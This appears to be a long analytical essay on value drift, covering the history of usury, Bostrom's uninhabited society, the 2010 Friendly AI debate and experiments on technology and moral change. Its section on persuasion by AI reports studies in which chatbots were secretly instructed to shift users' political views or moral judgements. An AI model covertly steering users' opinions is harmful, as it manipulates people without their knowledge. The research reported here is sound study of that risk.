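# Value drift under technological change: small drifts, indefensible departures, and what Friendly AI aims to prevent

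## The question and the terms it needs

Value drift is a change in what people or their successors care about that follows no standard the earlier people would accept. LessWrong, a discussion site that hosted much of the debate, defines it more broadly as any change over time in the goals of a person or an AI system. The narrower definition doesn't count changes of mind made for good reasons. Human values have shifted many times, often alongside changes in technology and trade, and most people now approve of many of those shifts. But philosophers have also described futures that almost anyone alive today would see as the loss of everything worth having. The dispute is about what separates harmless changes from ruinous ones, and whether anyone could prevent the ruinous ones without locking in present opinions.

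### Two changes compared

Norman Jones (2008), in *Usury*, recounts that by the late Middle Ages Christian theologians agreed that lending money for a guaranteed return was damnable. Aristotle's views supported them, since he thought money barren and held that nobody can rent out a thing that is consumed when used. St Jerome had equated usury with murder. As the demand for capital grew, some theologians, including Gabriel Biel and John Eck, argued that a lender commits usury only if he means to oppress the borrower. In a letter of 1545, John Calvin observed that two Hebrew words are translated as "usury", one meaning to bite and the other to take a legitimate increase, and concluded that scripture forbids only the biting loan. On this reading, a merchant who would profit from the money could pay interest on it, the working poor should repay only the sum they borrowed, and the destitute should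 receive a gift. By the eighteenth century most Protestant thinkers had stopped worrying about usury, and early in the nineteenth the Roman Congregations ruled that Catholics who lent at a moderate rate did not sin.

The contrasting case is an imaginary one, which Nick Bostrom (2004) presents in *The Future of Human Evolution* as a possibility, not a forecast. He supposes that people learn to scan a brain and run it as software, and that some of these uploaded minds make many copies of themselves and compete for work. Engineers then find out how to isolate single abilities, such as arithmetic or language, as modules, and how to connect modules from different minds. An upload that buys its arithmetic from a specialist does better than one that does its own, and the same is true of language and eventually of running its own life. Competition removes the uploads that would rather keep their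 abilities, which Bostrom likens to people who knit their own cardigans. The society that remains may be rich and more intricate than anything on Earth today, yet contain nobody who feels anything. Bostrom calls it "an uninhabited society". He objects to the machines' lack of consciousness, not to their replacing biological humans, since he thinks a mind on silicon could matter just as much.

The empty civilization of modules is worse partly because no one is left to benefit from its wealth or to say that the change was a mistake. Europe after its change still had borrowers, lenders and critics, who could raise the old objection again. Nineteenth-century socialists did so, and Islamic banks act on a version of it today. The difference cannot be that people at the start would have disliked the end, because that is true of both stories.

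The rest of the answer depends on what the earlier people would have said had they understood what was coming. Calvin argued from the same scriptures and the same concern for the poor as the men who condemned interest. A medieval canon lawyer who watched a loan build a profitable mill might have accepted interest without giving up what he cared about most. It is hard to imagine an explanation that would lead a person today to welcome a world with no experiences in it. But the test is imperfect, because informed people can disagree. Martin Luther knew Eck's argument and rejected it. Jones reports that Luther considered anyone who charged interest a thief and murderer who deserved no burial in consecrated ground. A rule that required the consent of every informed person in 1520 would therefore have kept the ban.

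Bostrom describes another world, in which the workers remain conscious but competition has selected for ceaseless, repetitive drudgery, and humour, love, art and friendship have disappeared because they no longer give a competitive advantage. Most readers will think that world a disaster too, though they may find it harder to say at what point it became one.

### Values, and the things that look like changes in them

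A value is whatever a person or group counts as a reason for preferring one outcome to another: honesty, say, or the health of one's children. People hold some values for their own sake and others for what they lead to. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, illustrates this with a man whose sister has pneumonia. He wants her to live, and that is a terminal value, which does not depend on any further result. He also wants to give her penicillin, but only because he expects it to cure her, and so the wish is an instrumental value. A simple model of choice keeps the two apart. Let U(O) be how much the man values an outcome O, and let P(O | A) be how likely he thinks O is if he takes action A. The expected utility of the action is then

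EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A),

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes, and he picks the action that scores highest. Set U at 1 if the sister lives and 0 if she dies. If he gives her a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and 0.3 without it, penicillin scores 0.9 against 0.3 and he administers it. Now suppose he comes to believe that penicillin is what makes people ill, so that the two probabilities change places. He will fight to keep the drug away from her. His behaviour has reversed, and so has his attitude to penicillin, yet U is exactly what it was.

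The model separates four kinds of change that a historian might record alike as "values changed". A change in terminal values is a change in U. A change in beliefs alters P, and instrumental values change as a result. A change in circumstances alters what people can do and what their actions actually lead to. In biblical times the typical loan went to a neighbour in trouble, but by Calvin's day many loans went to merchants, so the same wish to protect the poor could support banning interest in the first setting and permitting it in the second. Finally, one population can replace another without any individual's values changing, because those who hold one set of values die out or fail and holders of another set take their place. This is what happens to the uploads who wanted to keep their abilities.

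On this analysis, the acceptance of interest may hardly have been a change in terminal values. Catholic Answers' *Did the Church Change Its Stance on Usury* notes a similar dispute among Catholics over whether the Church repudiated its earlier teaching or developed it. There is some evidence for each side. Calvin's letter seems to apply an old standard to new facts. On the other hand, the Fugger banking family supported Eck while he defended a rate of five per cent. In 1624 the English Parliament lowered the legal maximum from ten per cent to eight, but added that its toleration of usury did not repeal the "law of God in conscience". Many of its members still believed God had condemned what they were allowing. Later approval probably came partly from reasoning and partly from getting used to the practice, and the historical record does not show in what proportion.

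Yudkowsky thinks that the human brain stores means and ends mixed together, so that "we should ban guns" and "we should save lives" feel like beliefs of the same type, and that people can discover their own terminal values only through an error-prone search. The distinction between terminal and instrumental values, which is exact in the model, is therefore often blurred in people. This complicates any proposal to protect terminal values while leaving instrumental ones free to change.

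A terminal value can change for the better only if there is some standard for judging the change. Yudkowsky (2009) uses the word *metamorals* for the standards by which people judge and revise their own moral views. If a woman finds that a rule she has always kept makes everyone worse off, herself included, she must either drop the rule or accept the harm, and whatever she consults in deciding is part of her metamorals. Calvin's principle that one should judge people by their circumstances rather than by legal definitions was also such a standard. *Value is Fragile*, where the word comes from, opens with the claim that a future will hold almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals and metamorals reliably and in detail. Metamorals matter here because a future that inherited only the morals of one particular year would have no means of correcting them.

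*Reflective endorsement* is the approval a person would still give after learning the relevant facts and thinking the matter through. A student might visit a slaughterhouse and begin to care about animals. If she would stand by the change after hearing every argument against it, she endorses it on reflection. A man might take a demanding job to provide for his family and, ten years later, care a good deal about the money and not much about the family. No argument persuaded him, and his younger self would have been appalled to see the outcome. He has undergone value drift, which commonly happens when a means slowly turns into an end.

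*Value lock-in* is a state in which one set of values controls the future and nobody can revise it. If medieval canonists had been able to fix the beliefs of all later generations, the ban on interest would still stand, and no reformer like Calvin could have reopened the question. A society that feared drift enough might seek that power, which is why many people who dislike drift dislike the proposed remedies more.

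### The exchange of October 2010

Much of the argument developed around Friendly AI, a project Yudkowsky began around 2000 to build a very powerful AI whose goals make the future go well. He set out an early version in the book-length *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). The usual reason for such a project, given by Muehlhauser and Helm in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), is that an AI able to improve itself might become so powerful that people could not stop it from achieving its goals, and the result could be disastrous if those goals differed from human ones. The project was based at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit. The charity evaluator GiveWell, in *Singularity Summit* (2010), summarized the institute's mission as reducing the risks of AI that far exceeds human abilities. Yudkowsky's best-known proposal for the goals themselves, coherent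 extrapolated volition, would have the AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had matured further. An AI that could hold the whole future to some set of values could end value drift or carry out the worst drift imaginable, so its builders would have to decide which changes in values to allow.

On 29 October 2010 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel attacked the reasoning behind the project in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He had praised *Creating Friendly AI* when it appeared, had held the title of Director of Research at the institute, and was still one of its advisors. Readers who shared the institute's outlook had been telling him that his own AI project might kill everyone, and he was tired of it. He disputed the claim that anyone who builds advanced AI without a design for provably safe AI will very probably cause human extinction. As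 he reconstructed it, one premise was that human value is fragile, so a machine with roughly human values would soon diverge into something with little or no respect for them. Goertzel replied in five sentences that he doubted human value was "particularly fragile". It had "evolved and morphed over time" and would continue to do so, it already took several forms, it would probably evolve together with AI, and he thought it "fairly robust".

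Taken strictly, this is a claim about how values change. Goertzel does not say in the passage that the changes are good, or that any change would be acceptable. He also leaves unclear what is robust about something that keeps changing. He presumably means that whatever matters most has survived every change so far. Bostrom had questioned that kind of inference six years earlier, arguing that past progress may have owed a lot to luck and that even an inevitable trend need not continue.

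The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Goertzel on Friendly AI*. His post quotes Goertzel's, and another writer was quoting it by 30 October, so it must date from one of those two days. "Like Ben," he wrote, he thought it "ok (if not ideal)" for later generations to hold different values, just as people today differ from their forebears. The approval is Hanson's addition, since Goertzel had only said that values were robust. They also disagreed about the facts. Hanson thought that uncontrolled evolution in a competitive world would inevitably produce creatures whose values differ from ours and who behave in ways we dislike. He saw little point in trying to coordinate against this any time soon, because he thought that attempting world government to prevent it was the greater risk. His acceptance of drift thus depends partly on how risky he thought prevention would be, and someone who thought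 it much less risky could share all his other premises and still want to prevent drift.

Vladimir Nesov answered both of them on 30 October in "Value Deathism". He observed that people who believe death is unavoidable tend to persuade themselves that it is desirable, and he saw the same tendency in the calm acceptance of value change. He argued that if later agents have different values, the future will not be arranged according to ours and will be much less good than it could have been, whether the change is sudden or gradual. Stopping the change may be very hard or even impossible, but that does not make the loss any smaller. Hanson already grants some of this when he writes "if not ideal". He and Nesov still disagree about how large the loss is and whether it would justify the kind of power that could prevent it.

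Three positions emerge from the exchange. Nesov holds that every unguided change in values is a loss, however slow. Someone who agrees can still welcome the acceptance of charging interest on loans, as long as it came from a better understanding of what loans do. But on this view even the mild drift of an ordinary century makes the future worse, so he needs to show that small changes do enough harm to be worth fighting.

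Hanson holds that such change is acceptable. The view is appealing because every generation has held values its ancestors would have deplored, and few people now wish the ancestors had been able to prevent this. But those changes all occurred among beings who had lives of their own, so they are not a precedent for Bostrom's uninhabited society.

The remaining position is that people should tolerate most drift and prevent only *indefensible departures*, meaning changes that earlier people would reject even after fully understanding the results and the reasons for them. Neither Hanson nor Nesov defended it in these posts. Goertzel came nearest. He did not want the human race wiped out or anyone forced to become more than human, and he wanted old-fashioned people to be able to carry on if they chose. Two years later, in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt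 (2012) still thought a guarantee of friendliness unlikely, but denied that the only options were therefore to throttle AI development or proceed recklessly. A defender of this middle position needs a test that accepts Calvin's argument but rules out the slide into the uninhabited society. People would also have to apply that test in advance, when some of them will be as certain as Luther was.

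## How technology changes what people value

A test for ruinous drift would have to work while a change is still under way, so it requires some idea of how such changes start. In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, Danaher and Sætra (2023) sort the historical cases into six mechanisms. A technology can add options, alter the burdens of a decision, make new relationships possible, change what the people in a relationship expect of each other, shift power between them, or change how they see a situation. Danaher and Sætra define moral change as a change in what people take to be good or right and in how they act on it. A case can therefore count as moral change even if nobody's terminal values have changed, which is probably true of several of the best-known cases.

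### Options, costs, power and perception

The mechanical ventilator let doctors keep a patient's body alive after the brain had stopped working, and so preserve organs for transplant that would once have been lost. This raised the new question of whether they might keep a body going for this purpose. Most ethicists eventually agreed that they might, preferably with the patient's prior consent, and medicine acquired a new definition of death, brain death. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, a reply to Danaher and Sætra, treats such concepts as the link between a technology and its moral effects. On that reading, the old values survived. A surgeon in 1940 and one in 1990 could agree that nobody may kill a patient for his organs, and disagree only about which patients were alive. A sceptic might suspect that the demand for organs drove the redefinition. If so, people had begun to give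 the dying less weight relative to patients waiting for a transplant, and the new concept made this change hard to notice.

Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors stress that people in such periods are uncertain what their own morality requires of them. Their examples are brain death, the early pregnancy test and the contraceptive pill.

Sex outside marriage had been taboo partly because it often led to unwanted pregnancy. The pill and other cheap contraceptives made that norm less risky to break. By the estimates that Danaher and Sætra quote, contraception cut the risk of pregnancy from more than 85 per cent a year to less than 5 per cent. In the expected-utility model, a couple could value intimacy and dread an unwanted child as much as their grandparents had, and still choose differently, because P, the probability of pregnancy, had changed. So far, the case resembles that of interest on loans.

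The economist Marina Adshade describes a further effect of contraception. Once more people were having sex outside marriage, some skipped contraception or found it failed. Even at a risk of 5 per cent a year, about two women in five would conceive within ten years (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). As births outside marriage became more common, they lost much of their stigma. Contraception had weakened the main practical reason for the taboo on sex outside marriage, but it gave nobody a reason to think better of unmarried mothers. That stigma seems to have faded largely because people got used to them. Even so, the change may well have been an improvement.

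Technology can also make a norm harder to break. A girl in a strict religious community could once ignore its rules among friends, but when everyone carries a camera, she risks exposure and punishment.

When technology shifts power, people's behavior may change well before their values do. The sociologist Stephen Barley, another of Danaher and Sætra's sources, studied American car dealers. Until about 2000, the typical customer knew little about prices and found it hard to walk out of the showroom, while salespeople lied to ingratiate themselves and faked urgency. Customers who shopped by phone and internet could compare dealers and hang up, and the salespeople who dealt with them bargained more honestly. Nobody can tell from the outside whether these salespeople had come to care about honesty or had only noticed that lying no longer worked, and after twenty years of selling honestly, a salesperson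 might not know either.

Washing machines and ready meals changed what members of a household expected of each other, though accounts differ on how. According to the economist Jeremy Greenwood, they made it possible for women to consider careers, and women were soon expected to have them, so a woman who stayed at home might seem not to be contributing enough. Sceptics answer that the machines mostly raised the standard of cleanliness and kept women at home doing more washing than before.

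The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that obstetric ultrasound presents the foetus as a separate being and also as a possible patient, whose defects parents can discover before deciding, where abortion is available, whether to continue the pregnancy. The scan probably strengthened the conviction of people who already thought of the foetus as an unborn child. Others came to think of having a child as a choice that continues after conception. Because the same scan could push people in opposite directions depending on what they already valued, it would be rash to predict a technology's moral effect from the technology alone.

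### Foragers, farmers and competition between societies

Danaher and Sætra's list, which they do not claim is complete, leaves out competition, in which societies with one set of values outgrow or displace societies with another. Ancient DNA indicates that farming reached most of Europe with migrants from Anatolia, whose descendants came to far outnumber the local foragers. This left fewer and fewer people who held the foragers' values.

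The historian Ian Morris argues in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) that the way a society captures energy largely determines which values do well in it. Foragers live in small mobile bands with little to own or inherit. They tend to share, resist anyone who tries to become a boss, and tolerate a good deal of violence. Farming societies need people to work fields, store grain and obey, and their members mostly accept kings, inherited rank and the authority of husbands over wives. Industrial societies run on fossil fuels and on educated, mobile workers. Their members dislike political and sexual hierarchy, accept some inequality of wealth, and tolerate less violence than foragers or farmers do. Morris argues that societies whose values fit their source of energy tend to outcompete those whose values do not.

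Robin Hanson has told a related story on his blog since 2010. In his version, farming demanded dull work, self-denial, lifelong marriage and deference. These did not come easily to people with foragers' instincts, so farming societies enforced them through religion, conformity and fear. Wealth has since weakened the fear, and people in rich countries have drifted back towards forager tastes such as leisure, travel, equality and looser sexual rules. Morris would expect new values when a new source of energy arrives, whereas Hanson thinks a future population living close to subsistence, even one of uploads, would probably become more like farmers again.

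On either account, changes in values seem to follow changes in technology. Settled fields and stored grain made hierarchy useful, and people came to admire kings and slavery later. Value drift is still a worry if technology drives it, because an outcome can be terrible by earlier standards whether the change in values came before or after the change in technology. Someone might object that anyone who wants to influence the long run should attend to technology and economics instead. This objection has force against people who would protect values by argument alone, since persuading a few farmers to think like foragers would not have changed much.

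There is also evidence that values can vary independently of material conditions and may influence them. Rates of vegetarianism have differed between India and southern China for centuries, although the climate and crops are fairly similar. *Cultures and Persons* describes an analysis of 49 nations by the political scientist Christian Welzel, who studied "emancipative" values, which put personal freedom above obedience to the group. National wealth predicted a rise in these values, and the values also predicted a rise in wealth. Welzel extrapolated some missing early figures, so the second finding needs caution. If competition between societies became much weaker, accidents of culture would have more influence on what people value.

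### What surveys and old books record

If industry and wealth pushed everyone's values in the same direction, nations' values should have grown more alike in recent decades. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, tested this with the World Values Survey, whose interviewers have asked people around the world many of the same questions since 1981. They used answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries to 40 questions that appeared in every round. They converted each answer to a scale from 0 to 1, averaged the answers to each question within each country, and measured disagreement between nations by the standard deviation of the country averages.

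The disagreement grew on 27 of the 40 questions. It rose by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61 per cent on euthanasia, and by 42 per cent on whether obedience is an important quality in children. When first interviewed, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis called obedience important. By the latest round, the share had fallen to 18 per cent in Australia and risen to 49 per cent in Pakistan. In most cases, though, the gap widened because views changed in rich Western countries while average views in Asia and Africa stayed roughly the same. Neighbouring countries became more alike, and the worldwide divergence slowed in the later rounds.

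Income does not explain the pattern by itself, which counts against any simple rule that wealth produces liberal values. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong. Acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them widened by half. China's takeover of Hong Kong in 1997 may have contributed to this difference. The study also did not measure technology directly.

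In *World Value Drift*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson called these findings "mildly good news for value diversity and drift", since the rest of the world was not following the West. But he added that elites everywhere probably were following it, and that other people tend to follow elites eventually. The findings fit less well with a simple version of his own theory, in which growing wealth should have loosened farmer norms in Asia much as it did in Europe.

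Surveys of this kind cover only about forty years, so researchers have used books to study longer trends. They have reached opposite conclusions about whether people have come to care more about distant others. Leach, Kitchin and Sutton (2023), in *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals and the environment*, studied 84 nouns, such as "sister", "beggar", "dog" and "river", in English-language books. For each decade from the 1830s to the 1990s, they measured how much more closely each noun was associated with words like "care" and "sympathy" than with words like "neglect" and "apathy". The association with concern grew modestly overall, and grew more for marginalized people than for family and friends.

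*On the Post-Enlightenment Evolution of Moral Universalism* (Jetter, 2024) measures moral language in some 15 million books in six languages, published between 1800 and 2000. It subtracts the share of words about communal values (loyalty and authority), which bind people to a group, from the share about universal values (care and fairness), which apply to anyone. The difference fell in all six languages. In American English, the universal share fell from 0.39 to 0.33 per cent of all words, while the communal share rose from 0.65 to 0.72 per cent. In four of the languages the difference rose again late in the twentieth century, which Jetter thinks may be why commentators today feel so optimistic.

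Both results could be correct. Writers might mention fairness less often but describe strangers with more sympathy. The growing number of scientific books cannot explain the conflict, because each trend also appears in fiction alone. But the words in books are a poor guide to what people would give up to help a foreigner, and the popular claim that moral concern has widened steadily for two centuries remains unproven.

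### Persuasion by AI systems

Ventilators and washing machines changed morality as a side effect, but AI has also made it easier to change people's minds on purpose. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report experiments with 76,977 participants in which 19 language models argued about 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasive effect by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also made its statements less accurate.

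In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they say. An AI limited to human length and speed did no better than coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for about 90% of the variation in effect between the groups. When the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from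 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

These participants had agreed to sit through a long argument, whereas Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied more ordinary use. They built a chatbot, gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it, and then, for some of them, secretly instructed it to argue subtly against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the conversation came near the subject. After eight weeks, attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote, those shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points. Two in five users never encountered the argument, and those with the altered chatbot found it more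 biased and were less inclined to keep using it. A company would therefore have a hard time shifting opinion on one policy by stealth. However, eight weeks is short, and the result may not carry over to a child who grows up with such an assistant.

None of these experiments shows that people's values changed. Support for a basic income is an opinion about a means to an end. Someone who supports the policy after hearing a dozen claims about poverty has changed their beliefs (P) and kept their values (U). Factual claims were important to the persuasion, which suggests that much of it worked this way. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones did, which matters for whether such a change deserves respect, but not for whether it was a change in beliefs or values.

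People's actions are often better evidence of their values than what they tell a researcher. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation with an AI made participants 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition, but its effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. Hackenburg and colleagues also had an AI and professional fundraisers ask people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised about 21 pence more per person than a neutral chat did. When the team offered a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect, so the people who had given more had apparently not become more charitable.

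The experiment that comes closest to measuring values is also the smallest. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements and four with a control chatbot. Their judgements shifted in the intended direction, some towards strictness and some towards leniency, by between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations. Two weeks later the shifts were larger, between 1.0 and 2.1. Participants had not noticed any attempt to persuade them. The growth is surprising because effects faded in the large studies, and a sample of 53 can easily exaggerate an effect. Participants' views about punishment also did not change. Someone who had come to think an act much worse would normally want it punished more, so these people may have revised their verdicts on particular stories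 without changing what they valued.

### Drugs, implants and genes

Some medical treatments alter what people want. Dopamine agonists, which doctors prescribe for Parkinson's disease, lead a minority of patients to compulsive gambling, shopping or sex, and the urges usually fade when the dose is lowered. Semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, reduces appetite, and many users report that they think about food less. In 2014 Dutch psychiatrists described a man whose obsessive-compulsive disorder they had treated with electrodes deep in the brain. He had never been a great music lover, but he developed a passion for Johnny Cash, which disappeared whenever the stimulator's batteries ran down.

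That last case was probably a minor change in a terminal value, since the man enjoyed the songs for their own sake and no argument had led him to them. But his doctors had not intended the change and could not have produced it deliberately. No drug or implant is known to install a chosen moral conviction. The implants that let paralysed people move a cursor read brain signals and do not change the user's motives. Gene editing is even further from being a way to change values. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited human embryos, but he was trying to make them resistant to HIV. Temperament depends on a great many genetic variants with tiny effects, and nobody knows how to edit them to produce a chosen temperament.

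Everything beyond this is forecast. Some writers expect that superhuman AI would soon understand the brain well enough to strengthen or remove almost any drive, and would tailor entertainment and conversation to each person closely enough to shape what they want. A person, a parent or a government could then change U directly, without altering anybody's options, costs or beliefs. Parents might make cruelty rare. An employer might produce workers who love drudgery, which could bring about the world of joyless labour that Bostrom describes without generations of competition. Patients who take a drug that changes their desires can usually stop, and they can remember what they used to want, but children born with edited motives would have no earlier wants to return to and would pass the edit on to their own children.

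## When a small change in values causes a large loss

Parents who edited their children to love drudgery would be making a large change in values. Most changes are smaller, but "small" can mean two things. A change is small in size if the new values closely resemble the old. It causes a small loss if the world people make by pursuing the new values is nearly as good, judged by the old values, as the world they would otherwise have made. Let U be the old values and V the new. If a is the best outcome people could reach by pursuing U, and b is the outcome they reach by pursuing V, the loss is U(a) − U(b). The disagreement between Nesov and Hanson is largely about how great this loss can be when the change in values is modest in size.

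### What Nesov's argument establishes

Nesov's argument in *Value Deathism* is short, and it helps to set out its steps:

1. Unless someone prevents it, later agents will have values that differ from ours.
2. Agents who control the future arrange it to suit the values they have.
3. So later agents will arrange the future to suit values other than ours.
4. A future that suits other values is much less good, by our values, than one that suits ours.
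5. So unless someone prevents the change, the future will be much less good by our values, whether the change is sudden or gradual.

History supports the first premise. The second fails where competition leaves agents no choice, but a future shaped by competition would not suit our values either. People also have a stake in what happens after they die. As one commenter on the post pointed out, nobody would take $1,000 on condition that torturers seize their family a minute after their death.

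The fourth premise is partly true by definition. Since a is the best outcome by the standard of U, b cannot be better, so the loss cannot be negative. But the premise is that b is "much less good", and Nesov's post contains no argument for the "much". If the loss from an ordinary century's drift were a tenth of one per cent, the rest of the argument could be correct and Hanson could still reasonably decide that preventing it did not justify world government.

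Another reader objected that "optimized" means nothing until someone specifies the values used to judge the future. After a drift, the same future is worse by the old values and better by the new ones. Nesov's premises survive this objection because he wrote that the future would not be optimized "according to our values". The objection is stronger against his further claim that losing the future is simply "not OK". A canon lawyer in 1300 could have used the same five steps to argue against accepting loans at interest, such as today's mortgages. Nesov can answer that people can judge only by their own values, and that the canon lawyer was right by his. But then the argument gives later people no reason to regret the change.

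A subtler reply came from a commenter whose present values include letting later people decide. He expected to revise his values in light of the future if he lived to see it, and he wanted to do so. If he didn't live that long, he still wanted the decisions to fall to people who had seen that future and thought about it. For someone like this, U covers who makes the decisions as well as what they decide, and a world still run on his 2010 opinions would score badly. The fourth premise is therefore false of changes that people make after this kind of reflection, though it may still be true of changes caused by competition or by a drug in the water supply.

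It was also unclear whose values were at stake. One commenter pointed out that "our values" could mean either those of modern, educated Westerners or a core shared by every civilization so far, such as the belief that you should not stab someone who has just saved your life. He thought that Goertzel and Hanson meant the modern values while Yudkowsky was worried about the core, in which case both sides could be right. But he admitted that he could not define either set precisely, which makes it harder to protect the core and leave the rest alone.

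### Losing one component

*Value fragility* is the claim that a future strongly optimized for slightly different values would be worth little by the original ones. Yudkowsky argues for it in *Value is Fragile* by imagining minds that have almost all of human value but lack one part.

Yudkowsky imagines minds that each lack one human value. A mind without boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over, works out the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. A second mind has boredom but doesn't care whether its feelings are about something real. It feels that it has made a great discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, and has done none of these things. A third mind values real discoveries but not anyone's experience of them, so it goes on discovering things with nobody there to enjoy it, much like Bostrom's uninhabited society. Yudkowsky says he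 does not know whether this third mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him. He also writes that there is more than one value whose loss alone would destroy all value, though this isn't true of every value.

Yudkowsky argues that efficient agents don't need the human kind of boredom. Someone who wants only good dinners should try enough restaurants to find an excellent one and then eat there every night. An efficient agent explores in the same way and stops when more exploring is no longer worthwhile. People want some novelty even then, which he regards as an accident of evolution. Even a superior intelligence without this desire would have no reason to acquire it, so the loss would be permanent. A weakened desire could still recover, because people who care a little about something can argue for more of it.

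Yudkowsky would welcome a galaxy of beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to understand, and he thinks success would look like that. But he argues that the wish for such variety is itself a human value, and that the variety won't come about unless something with that value works toward it. His *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) recommends that a machine learn human values in detail as a basis for further reflection, not to keep them exactly as they are.

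The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), cites an objection from Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI. She points out that the examples are all special kinds of "slightly different", since each deletes a component entirely. Grace compares this to describing a face and forgetting to mention the nostrils. A person listing human values might well make that kind of mistake. A system that has learned from many examples makes different mistakes, and its imperfect idea of a face would usually still look very much like a face. Her point applies to people too, since children learn values from examples rather than lists.

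Yudkowsky has sometimes made the broader claim that if someone had an exact, thousand-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to alter it at random, the value of the result would fall off rapidly. That is plausible for a compact code, just as changing one letter of a recipe can turn salt into malt. But generations do not inherit values as strings of bytes, and a change that is tiny in one description may be huge in another. Coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, uses another measure, extrapolation distance, which is how hard a wish would be to explain to the person who has it now. The useful question about value drift is which changes upbringing, persuasion, competition or editing can actually produce, and whether deletions are among them.

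### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much depends on the kind of change. Suppose that a society has one unit of free time to divide between discovery and friendship. It gives x to discovery and y to friendship, so x + y = 1. Suppose also that its original values are

U = 0.5√x + 0.5√y.

Because of the square roots, each extra unit of a good adds less to the score than the one before. The best division is half and half, which scores 0.707. If the weights drift to 0.6 for discovery and 0.4 for friendship, people give each good a share proportional to the square of its new weight, so x is about 0.69 and y about 0.31. This world scores 0.693 by the original formula, a loss of about 2 per cent. If people instead stop caring about friendship, they set x = 1, and the score falls to 0.5, a loss of 29 per cent.

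Suppose instead that the original values are

U = √(xy),

so that each good is worth little without the other. Half and half is again best and scores 0.5. If the exponents drift from 0.5 each to 0.6 and 0.4, people choose x = 0.6 and y = 0.4, which scores 0.490. The loss is again about 2 per cent. But if they drop friendship, y is zero and so is the score.

| Original values | Loss when the weights shift to 0.6 and 0.4 | Loss when people drop friendship |
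|---|---|---|
| 0.5√x + 0.5√y | about 2% | about 29% |
| √(xy) | about 2% | 100% |

Slight reweighting generally loses little value because, at the best division of time, an hour moved from friendship to discovery gains almost as much as it loses. With the second formula and exponents of 0.5 + d and 0.5 − d, the fraction of value that remains is √(1 − 4d²). A shift of 0.05 loses half a per cent of the value, 0.1 loses 2 per cent, and 0.2 loses about 8. The loss grows steeply as one exponent nears zero. With exponents of 0.99 and 0.01, people still give friendship a little weight, but 80 per cent of the value has gone. A series of small shifts in the same direction could therefore add up to a large loss.

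The difference between 29 and 100 per cent depends on whether one good can make up for the lack of another. Yudkowsky assumes in his examples that it cannot. If someone thinks a society of friendless discoverers would be sad but still worth having, their view is closer to the first formula. Human values probably contain both patterns. Consciousness is the most convincing case of a good that the others cannot replace, since it is hard to see any value in a friendship that nobody experiences. Boredom is a less clear case, because some people would happily accept a perfect afternoon repeated for ever.

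Adding a new value also causes a loss, because it competes for the same time. If the society comes to care equally about a third good, each good gets a third of the time, and the loss measured by the original values is 18 per cent on the first formula and 33 per cent on the second. A commenter on Nesov's post offered the example of puberty, which gives most people a strong desire that no argument led them to. The desire takes up much of their time, yet few adults wish to be rid of it.

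The share of Australians who think obedience is important in a child has fallen, but they seem to be giving obedience less weight relative to other values, not abandoning it. Most changes that historians and survey researchers record are probably similar, which would help to explain why Goertzel found human value robust. Bostrom's modular minds have lost a component completely, and there is no precedent for that.

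### Goals that agree until the options change

The society in the example always chooses between the same two goods, but technology adds new options. Suppose someone invents an artificial companion that provides the feeling of friendship in a tenth of the time, and let z be the time people spend with it. Under the original values, z has no weight because only actual friendship counts. Suppose also that people's values had already drifted a little, so that they cared about the feeling and counted y + 10z where their grandparents counted only y. Before the invention, both generations would have divided their time in exactly the same way, and nobody watching them could have detected the drift.

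After the invention, people with the drifted values give up their friends. If both generations multiply the two goods, as in the second formula, half the time goes to discovery and half to the companion, and the original score is zero. The additive formula, which gave little loss before, now gives a loss of about 79 per cent, because the companion provides so much for each hour that people also take most of their time away from discovery. The same change in values caused little or no loss before the invention, but destroyed most or all of the original score afterwards because people could do more.

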